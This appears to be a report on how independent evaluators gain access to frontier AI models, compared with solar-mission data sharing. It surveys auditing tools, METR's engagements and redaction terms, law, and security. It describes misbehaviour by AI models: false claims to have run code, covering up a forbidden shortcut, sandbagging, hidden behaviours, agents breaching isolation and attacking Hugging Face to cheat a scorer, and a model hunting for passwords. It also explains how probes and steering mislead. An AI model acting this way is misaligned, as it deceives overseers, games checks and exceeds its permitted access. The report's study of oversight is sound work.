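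Internals can also help distinguish a mistake from a lie. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a session in which an early version rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. The model reported that its second strategy had won decisively "in my runs", but it had no means of running code. A reader could tell from the conversation that the claim was false. The translated activations suggested that the model also represented it as false, with phrases such as "never actually ran it in the session".

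In another case, Mythos Preview was supposed to avoid certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and used it without saying so. The researchers found nothing suspicious in the activations while the model was writing the search, which suggests that the broad search was an accident. Signs of cheating appeared in the activations only after the search returned the answer. The written reasoning revealed the cover-up but did not show that the search was innocent.

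### Do auditors with access find more?

Several experiments have tested this on models with problems that researchers planted deliberately, so that they could check the auditors' conclusions.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide what they can do, which researchers call sandbagging. It was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team of three or four people had to find the sandbagging models. In the first phase, it had 160 working hours and could read transcripts, vary prompts and use probes, but it could not train the models. It identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly labelled the remaining three as sandbagging.

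The team then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. It found the model it had missed, which brought its score to two out of five. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so fine-tuning is better for measuring what a model can do than for proving that it was sandbagging.

This was closer to a case study than a statistical test because it involved only one team and five models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *AuditBench* by using an AI model as the investigator. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could name ten suspected behaviours at the end.

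With ordinary chat alone, it found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools were all black-box and succeeded in 51.6 to 58.0 percent of runs. In each, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for an unusual way of questioning the target, such as making it continue raw text or begin its answer with chosen words. An ordinary chat window offers neither, so "black-box" here means more access than a customer usually gets.

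Tools that used the models' internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on some of the easier models. On models trained more strongly against confession, the investigator did worse with the tools than without them, by just under 4 percentage points on average. These results are closer to Google's position than to Casper's.

However, the experiment measured how well an investigator finds a hidden habit. It did not test whether a model that behaves well in a test would also behave well outside one, which Anthropic used steering to study. The investigator was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a better one might have learned more with the same tools.

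Newer tools have done better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A closer match to the original presumably means a better description. They tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly tried to please the system that graded it during training.

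Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor using these autoencoders found the model's hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without them, the auditor succeeded in less than 3 percent, even when it had other tools for examining the model's internals. The autoencoders clearly helped, but the auditor still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts.

### How the tools mislead

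Both sides in the sandbagging game learned that probes can be fooled. The team that prepared the models trained some of them to have harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives, and these caused false alarms in the deception probes. Anthropic found its probe for evaluation awareness somewhat noisy, and the probe's readings agreed only weakly with those of the tool that translates activations. A reading from one probe is therefore only a reason to investigate further.

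Steering can create the problem an evaluator is looking for. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent. Very strong steering can break a model altogether, and one model that Heidari and colleagues tested sometimes returned empty answers. Bad behaviour under steering shows that a model can behave that way in an artificial state. An evaluator needs further evidence, such as results from a more realistic test, to show that the model would also do so in ordinary use.

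Strengthening a pattern in a model's activations can also have the opposite effect from the one researchers expect. Mythos Preview once searched a computer's memory for passwords it was not supposed to have. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened a pattern they associated with unsafe code, the model became less likely to continue the search. It instead stopped and refused, apparently because the same pattern also represented the action as wrong. An evaluator who assumed that a stronger pattern meant more danger would have been mistaken.

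Translated activations are easy to read, so readers may trust them too much even though they often contain false details, such as phrases that never occurred in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur from word to word. They also checked that signs of evaluation awareness became rarer when they made tests more realistic or steered the model against awareness. But the figures are a poor measure of how common that awareness is. On one test in which the model could resort to blackmail, the tool found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, because the tool sampled only 50 words or word fragments from each long conversation.

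The method also takes a lot of computation. Someone has to train two copies of the model under study, then generate hundreds of words or word fragments to describe each activation. An outside evaluator without the model's weights would have to rely on the developer to build the tool, and would then want a way to check it.

### When documents are more useful

Casper and colleagues also asked for what they call outside-the-box access, meaning the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. For some questions, this is more useful than the weights. An evaluator who suspects that a developer trained a model on the questions in a public test could look for traces in the model, but searching the training data would be simpler.

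Anthropic's researchers also had difficulty tracing changes in Mythos Preview's bad behaviour to particular patterns in its activations. In some cases, they learned more from a plain text search of the training data for key phrases, which turned up examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

The two kinds of evidence are also useful together. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translated activations suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer.

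A model's activations and training data can't show why people made the decisions they did. A complete copy of the commands sent to SOHO would have shown that one was missing, but the investigation board needed interviews and internal records to learn why nobody had caught the mistake. An evaluator who wants to know whether a developer's staff raised concerns about a model, and how their managers responded, would have to ask the staff.

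## The terms on which evaluators are admitted now

METR spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers in the summer of 2026 and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff between August and October. Both companies admitted METR voluntarily, and each agreed with it on what it could see, how long it could stay and how much of its evidence would become public.

Two proposals from January 2026 help compare such arrangements. One grades the access an evaluator gets, and the other grades the confidence an audit justifies.

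### Levels of access

The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means. Charnock and colleagues tried to fill the gap with three access levels, which combine access to the model with information about it:

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses, for example | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
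| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the output | Topics left out of the training data, the model's standing instructions, a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some activations and word probabilities, and fine-tune on chosen examples | How the developer ran its own tests, how well its safety filters work | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: see all activations and gradients, and fine-tune with a custom objective | Full reports and transcripts of internal tests, a detailed breakdown of the training data | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

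The objective is the formula the training program uses to measure improvement. An evaluator who supplies her own examples but can't change this formula has grey-box access.

Black-box access can still reveal a lot. Besides the reasoning text, it may include copies of the model saved at different points during training, or a version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer may also switch off the filters that block dangerous questions. But the information that comes with AL1 can also be as little as a yes or no. In 2025 OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, and METR had to accept this without being able to check it.

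Charnock and colleagues treat time separately. They class one to three weeks as short, and outside evaluators had only one with Claude Sonnet 4.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues start from the reader of an audit, who wants to know how far to trust it. Their AI Assurance Levels run as follows:

- **AAL-1:** the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. This was the best existing practice in January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
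- **AAL-2:** the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. They propose this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3:** the auditor takes still less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks.
- **AAL-4:** the auditor checks continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company.

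Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels, for both technical and organisational reasons.

An audit can rank high on one of the two scales and low on the other. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model for a week can read every activation but does not know whether the company is using a more dangerous model internally, so her audit supports only a narrow conclusion. An auditor who has no access to the weights but reads the minutes of safety meetings and interviews the staff may learn more about the company's risks.

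### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Some 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they attacked it mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

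Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps in a draft report, and OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning and partly overlapped with the earlier set. METR also got more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

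The extra time let the investigators correct at least one basic misunderstanding. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", an agent's name that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some large project.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. This scope excluded the message boards that agents had been using during training since May, the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. The investigators could not query the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had to request data from OpenAI because they could not search its systems themselves, but they checked enough to be satisfied that they had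 the vast majority of the relevant data.

This barely counts as access to the model on Charnock's scale. But the investigators read the reasoning that hundreds of agents produced during a real attack, so there was no staged test for the agents to recognise. For questions about motive, that is probably more useful than a week of sending prompts.

METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models, because three people could not read transcripts of that length and had to delegate most of the work to AI. Much of the analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run some of the agents under investigation. METR warns that its AI analysts had much worse judgement than human researchers and that their work was hard to check. The SOHO inquiry made a similar compromise when it relied on Matra.

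OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the visit. METR's private report to the company quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to quote thirty publicly, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

OpenAI's stated policy, from November 2025, is to review outside assessors' work for confidentiality and factual accuracy before they publish. Its comments on METR's report went further, and METR also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of its text in response. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a fair chance to correct factual errors without undue influence on an auditor's conclusions. A change of emphasis falls somewhere between correcting an error and unduly influencing a conclusion.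 OpenAI did not give METR a chance to review its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication, although OpenAI had drawn on METR's work.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's larger investigation in 2026 examined the speed of Anthropic's research and how much of it was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic did not pay METR but let METR use its models for free. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered: figures on several stages of training, the computing power each used, test scores of unreleased models, and the company's forecasts for a future model.

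METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company kept the broadest conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

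The main evidence that remains is a combined score from many benchmarks. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can therefore argue about the published evidence, but they can't test the evidence METR relied on most the way Schunker and colleagues tested the claim about the Sun's core. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, notes that the missing parts include the analysis of what might slow the research down.

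METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that right, readers might have assumed the benchmark scores were the whole case.

The same access also exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested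 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Only someone who had read both versions could know how much doubt the public wording left out, though that wording was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but also calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could have redacted the private figures behind this criticism, but at least some of them appeared in print.

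### From a veto to a right to redact

Anthropic changed its terms while this work was going on. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its employees. The team's six members have company computers and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require some redactions. It cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

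It had a veto before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under the older terms, although it came out five days after the announcement. The table compares these engagements with a pilot in early 2026, in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents that four developers were using internally. The details of the pilot are from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

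| Engagement | What METR saw | What the company could do to the text | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Their most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning, and other non-public evidence | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, without editorial control | Removed nothing important, except where METR says so |
| OpenAI's agents | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages | Redact non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms | Limited direct quotation and removed some figures |
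| Anthropic's risk report, section on misalignment | The internal version of the report | Veto publication and redact any part | Redacted nothing |
| Speed of Anthropic's research | Internal data, documents and interviews over eleven weeks | Redact any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, where its redaction rights were strongest, but a great deal from the other team's review, where they were weaker. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues had read a single document for what they call a relatively lightweight review, while the other team had seen how the company trains its models. A company can withhold little from the public by redacting a review when the evaluator has seen little. Who decides what is confidential matters more as access deepens, and the company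 decided in every one of these engagements.

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full text of METR's report. White, the company's head in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). She wrote that the missing material was commercially very sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and gave no date after which Anthropic might release it.

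Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing such material, but not that this prevented the company from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His distinction is sound, and Brundage and colleagues make a similar one when they propose redacted audit reports for the public and complete ones for boards, executives and sometimes regulators. Anthropic could answer that a committee of politicians is less used to guarding technical secrets than METR is, but White did not make that argument.

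### What the government institutes get

Government evaluators also depend on developers' agreement for access. In August 2024 the US institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, the same kind of document that NASA and ESA use. The memoranda provided for access to major new models before and after release. The announcement only outlined the terms, whereas all 20 articles of the Ulysses agreement are public. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

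A government institute can use classified knowledge, for example about weapons, that a private evaluator can't obtain. This gives developers a reason to want its help, and may be the closest AI equivalent of ESA's offer of a place on a spacecraft. But it has not reliably led developers to allow more time for testing, as the UK institute's brief look at Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. One public body's access also doesn't extend to another. White praised Anthropic's partnership with the UK institute in the same letter that refused the Commons committee.

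### Rights of access in law

The European Union has gone furthest in making access a legal right. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, but does not require them to let outsiders do so. Under Article 92, however, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, or to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and can demand access through a software interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

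A developer that refuses the Commission access under Article 92 of the EU AI Act risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could begin to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. Article 92 doesn't mention weights or activations, so a developer might dispute whether "technical means" covers them. The right of access belongs to the Commission, so METR, which says on its website that it gives the AI Office technical assistance, could use it only as the Commission's appointed expert.

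The code of practice that accompanies the Act is more detailed, but signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign agree to have independent outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. Evaluations should generally last at least 20 business days, about four times as long as outsiders had with Claude Sonnet 4. Signatories also promise to give some evaluators free access to the model and its reasoning text after release, and to publish their criteria for judging applications, much as ESA did for SOHO's guests.

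The kind of access required is still open to argument. The code accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. If they are right, a company could sometimes satisfy the code without showing anyone its model's activations.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, report how far they involved outside evaluators. A developer could meet the reporting duty by saying that it involved none. A useful provision lets companies remove trade secrets or security details from what they publish, but requires them to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and to keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027,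 imposes similar duties to publish safety plans and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. Neither law gives an independent evaluator a right to examine a model.

No federal statute appears to do so either. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That wording leaves each company free to choose the evaluator and negotiate the terms. Congress could use its general power to demand documents, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that it subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report, but that would give Congress a single report, after the event.

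### What evaluators object to

Evaluators have few legal rights, so they need companies to keep inviting them. METR acknowledges in its report on OpenAI's agents that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it worried about discouraging others from calling in outsiders after an incident. These concerns influenced its judgement while it was drafting the report and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it suppressed a finding. But readers can't tell which sentences METR would have worded more critically if it had a right to return.

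Money is a smaller problem for METR than for an auditor that depends on clients' fees, because donors fund it. METR's *Updates* page records commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. Anthropic has also said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. But neither donor funding nor a ban on shareholding helps an evaluator if a developer stops inviting it.

Companies also influence results by choosing what to show evaluators. OpenAI selected the first transcripts, the dates and, with METR, the questions. METR noticed the gaps and OpenAI filled them. An evaluator on a single two-day visit would have had to publish what it had or not publish.

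Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, has a more basic objection to the arrangement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that an auditor needs clear claims to check and accepted methods for checking them, and that research on losing control of AI has neither. For example, there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. An auditor who approves a company based on secret evidence is therefore asking the public to trust a personal judgement.

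Anthropic takes the opposite view, at least for sensitive material. It wants to give a few evaluators deep access and let them publish reasoned conclusions, so that the public can rely on people who have seen the evidence. This works well when experts generally agree about the same evidence, as accountants mostly do about a set of accounts. But Cotra has the better argument when experts are unsure how to interpret the evidence, as they were here. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

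### Why developers hold back

Staff time is the weakest of the developers' reasons. Staff have to extract the data, answer questions and supervise the visitors, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the people who know how to do this safely may be busy. Nine researchers at OpenAI made time for METR during an emergency, which was a real demand on staff but a small one for a company with thousands of employees. Long evaluations can also delay a release. If the developer keeps changing the model in the meantime, the evaluator may have tested a version that customers never use.

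Competition is a bigger concern, because an evaluator who works with several developers can carry know-how from one to another without intending to. METR worked with four in its pilot alone. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions protect Anthropic's business, but anyone who thinks the industry is moving too fast, as its chief executive does, can also defend them on safety grounds. The same argument applies to nearly everything worth knowing about how a company makes a capable model. METR could report that Anthropic had used the argument, but had no one to appeal to against it.

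Giving evaluators access also creates a risk of theft. Even the word probabilities that come with grey-box access can help somebody work out a model's size and design, and access to activations and gradients raises the risk further. Attackers may also target an evaluator's own computers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and ran up a large bill on public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group got anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

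To protect developers' secrets, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name.

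## How the security problems differ

Space agencies also keep secrets, but mostly about hardware. On the solar missions, NASA and ESA put more effort into protecting a spacecraft's commands than its measurements.

### What the missions guard

American law treats much space technology as a matter of national defence. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control exports of weapons and military technology, and when ESA planned Solar Orbiter, the rules also covered nearly all American satellites and satellite parts. They apply to know-how as well as hardware, so an American engineer who explains a controlled design to a foreign colleague may be exporting it, even if both are in California. General scientific principles and published information are exempt.

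Suppose an American company makes a detector for a German-led instrument. The company needs permission to ship the detector, and probably also to email its circuit drawings. The team can publish the detector's solar wind readings because they wouldn't help anyone build another detector.

In its 2007 plan for Solar Orbiter, ESA made each principal investigator (PI) responsible for complying on time with ITAR, the US arms export rules. If the rules required surveillance, the PI had to report the requirement to ESA and pay for the surveillance. Every proposal had to identify the ITAR approvals it would need and allow time for them in its schedule. ESA treated export control as a source of delay and expense for the people building instruments. The same plan opened the data to everyone after three months.

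SOHO's operations centre at Goddard needed a different kind of protection. Instrument teams could send commands from their own institutes over public networks, so ESA required safeguards at both ends to confirm that a command came from the authorised team and had arrived intact. Within the centre, a filter separated the computers used for commanding from those connected to public networks. It let command computers fetch files from the public side but blocked access in the other direction.

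These precautions were meant to stop outsiders from interfering with SOHO. A forged command could ruin the spacecraft, whereas an intercepted image would reveal only what the public was going to see anyway. An AI developer worries more about information leaking out, but it also has to worry about interference if it lets an evaluator fine-tune or steer the model.

Solar data need protection only until the exclusive-use period ends, so nobody would need to recover a Solar Orbiter file that leaked in the second month.

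### Chinese scientists and NASA's public data

In September 2025 NASA barred Chinese nationals from its programmes, even if they had valid visas. They lost access to its computer systems and meetings from 5 September, according to anonymous accounts in AIP's *The Week of Sept. 15, 2025* (2025). RTHK's *Nasa blocks Chinese citizens from space programmes* (2025) reports that they could previously contribute as contractors or students, though not as staff. NASA confirmed that it was "restricting physical and cybersecurity access to our facilities, materials, and network", but did not say how many people this affected.

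Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from funding bilateral work with China or Chinese institutions. It applies based on where people work. Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates* explains that a Chinese graduate student at Northwestern can join a NASA project, while an American with a post at a Chinese university cannot. The 2025 restrictions apply based on nationality, so they are stricter, at least at NASA's own facilities.

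The public archives seem to have stayed open. NASA states in its guidance on the Wolf Amendment that Chinese institutions will continue to have access to its public data, and Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* repeats this. Neither mentions the 2025 restrictions, so STScI (2026) is better evidence. In August 2026, almost a year after NASA's decision, STScI, which runs the Hubble telescope's science programme, announced that users in China could not use its online computing platforms, even through a VPN. All the data in its archive remained open to them.

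That is an astronomy archive, but there is no sign that the solar archives have closed, and ESA keeps its own copies of SOHO's data in Europe. As Northwestern reads the law, an American with a NASA grant may not send project data directly to a partner at a Chinese university, although the partner may be able to download the same measurements from a public archive. Congress and NASA are restricting cooperation and the use of American facilities, but the measurements stay public.

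American controls on AI also concentrate on computing. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced AI chips in November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to use such chips over the internet even though the United States restricted their sale to China. The new rule does not cover model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. A similar rule on weights could leave a foreign evaluator waiting for a licence, much as a European instrument team waits for one under ITAR.

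### What a model can give away

The most detailed list of the risks is in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. The researchers drew on three workshops and consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluators and cybersecurity firms. Google supported the project. The researchers rate how much each kind of access increases each kind of risk, but they call these ratings indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

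For a comparison with solar data, it helps to sort the risks by what could get out:

| What gets out | Who is harmed | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The developer, and the public if the model is dangerous | No. Thieves can copy the file without limit and remove the safeguards |
| The model's design and training methods | The developer, and perhaps the public if a careless rival catches up | No, but the secret loses value as methods change |
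| Dangerous knowledge that the model produces | The public | Sometimes. A company can repair a software flaw, but nobody can recall instructions for a weapon |
| User data | The users | Partly. People can change a password but not their medical history |
| The evaluator's secret tests | The evaluator and everyone who relies on the results | Usually, if the evaluator has the time and money to write new tests |

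In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers. It placed no technical limits on what they could do with the model, and somebody soon published the weights on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The damage was small because LLaMA was weak by today's standards and Meta later released its successors openly. The same mistake with one of the best models of 2026 could do more damage, because the model would be more capable and its developer might not release its successors openly.

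Training methods are a less clear case. Hurel and colleagues mention a former Google employee whom American prosecutors accused of stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. He was an insider, and large developers already trust many insiders with such secrets. Admitting three more people under the same controls adds little to the risk of theft, but it adds more if they take notes home to an organisation with weaker security or later work with a competitor.

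Hurel and colleagues focus on what the developer could lose. But the evaluator's test questions also need to stay secret, since a developer could train its next model on them. When an evaluator runs tests on the developer's computers, the questions normally pass through systems where the developer's staff could read them. A government institute's questions about nuclear weapons may also contain classified information, and writing new questions after a leak would not undo that harm.

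According to the RUSI ratings, the riskiest permission is changing a model's internals, because an intruder could plant hidden behaviour that affects every later user. This danger seems easier to contain than theft, because the developer can give the evaluator a separate copy to change and delete it afterwards, so customers never use the altered version. But until it is deleted, the copy needs even better protection than the original, since the evaluator may have trained it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

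Attackers may also go through the evaluator to reach the developer. In August 2025, thieves stole login tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases. They used the tokens to take large amounts of data from those companies, which were exposed because they had trusted a supplier. The theft of METR's access key in March 2026 was much less serious, but an evaluator that holds keys to several developers' unreleased models is an attractive target.

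### How long it would take to steal a model

The weights of a frontier model have one natural protection, which is their size. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and its developer stores each one in 8 bits, or one byte. The file is then a trillion bytes, or one terabyte. If the developer lets only one gigabyte a day leave the computers that hold it, a thief needs about 1,000 days to get the whole file out:

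days = (number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8) ÷ bytes allowed out per day

After 1,000 days, the model would probably be obsolete, and somebody might have noticed the traffic. A thief satisfied with a rougher copy at 4 bits per weight would need 500 days. The limit must also apply to all exits combined, because ten accounts with a gigabyte each would cut the 1,000 days to 100.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) recommend limits of this kind, among other safeguards, in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, a study of how outsiders could safely examine general-purpose AI. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put preliminary outflow limits on the systems that hold its weights. These limits protect against theft by anyone, not only by evaluators.

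The limit barely protects smaller secrets. A gigabyte a day averages about 11,600 bytes per second. At that rate, a long technical manual on how the company trains its models, which might be a million bytes of text, would take less than a minute and a half to send. A prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, a recipe for a poison, or the questions in a secret test might each be a thousand bytes and take less than a tenth of a second.

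A thief can also copy much of what a model does without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used distillation on OpenAI's models. A gigabyte of text is roughly 250 million words and word fragments, so the limit that protects the weights for nearly three years would let a thief collect a great deal of training material on the first day. Developers therefore need a separate, much lower limit on answers, and someone to look for suspicious patterns in the questions.

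An outflow limit can also hinder honest work. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 activations in each layer for every word or fragment, at two bytes per activation. That makes two million bytes per fragment, so copying out all the activations for 500 fragments, about one page of text, would use up the day's gigabyte. An evaluator would do better to run her probe on the developer's computers and copy out only the scores.

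### Secure rooms and vetted people

The simplest way to keep files from leaving the developer is to have evaluators work on its premises. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this to remote evaluation because the developer keeps full control of the weights and training data. But they consider such visits currently unfeasible as a general rule. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants around the world, and governments may suspect foreign visitors of spying.

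This objection applies mainly to compulsory inspections across borders. Voluntary visits do happen, such as METR's to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, though METR mostly studied records and interviewed people rather than testing weights in a sealed room.

Working in a secure room is slower. Evaluators have to travel, leave their usual tools outside and perhaps do without the internet. METR needed AI models to read OpenAI's transcripts, and in a sealed room somebody would have had to install and approve those models first. Evaluators also depend on the host for computers and technical help. A secure room also can't stop people from remembering what they have seen. While a terabyte of weights is too much to memorise, an expert can easily remember a training trick that takes two sentences to explain.

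Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening for evaluators' staff, hardware keys for logging in, and accounts that expire automatically when the work ends. Contracts can also require evaluators to delete data and report breaches. Tlaie and Farrell add that confidentiality agreements must not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

Governments already vet officials who handle classified material, so their AI institutes have an advantage here. Private evaluators would have to build a similar system or borrow the government's. Vetting takes time and shrinks an already small pool of experts, particularly if it excludes people by nationality, as NASA's restrictions did. It is also much better at finding divided loyalties than at predicting carelessness. Tlaie and Farrell describe one such threat, an honest evaluator who leaves her login details in an unprotected folder.

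### Computers that neither side can read

Confidential computing tries to replace some of this trust in people with trust in a chip. It could work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a testing program, and both read its code.
2. A server loads the program into a protected area of its processor. The processor encrypts the memory there, so even the server's owner can't read it.
3. The processor calculates a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key from the factory. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on.
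4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the tests, both encrypted. Only the protected area can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the tests and releases the agreed results, and nothing else.

An outside audit of a frontier AI model keeps the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. A solar data archive needs no such protections, because its operators and the scientists who use it don't have to hide anything from each other.

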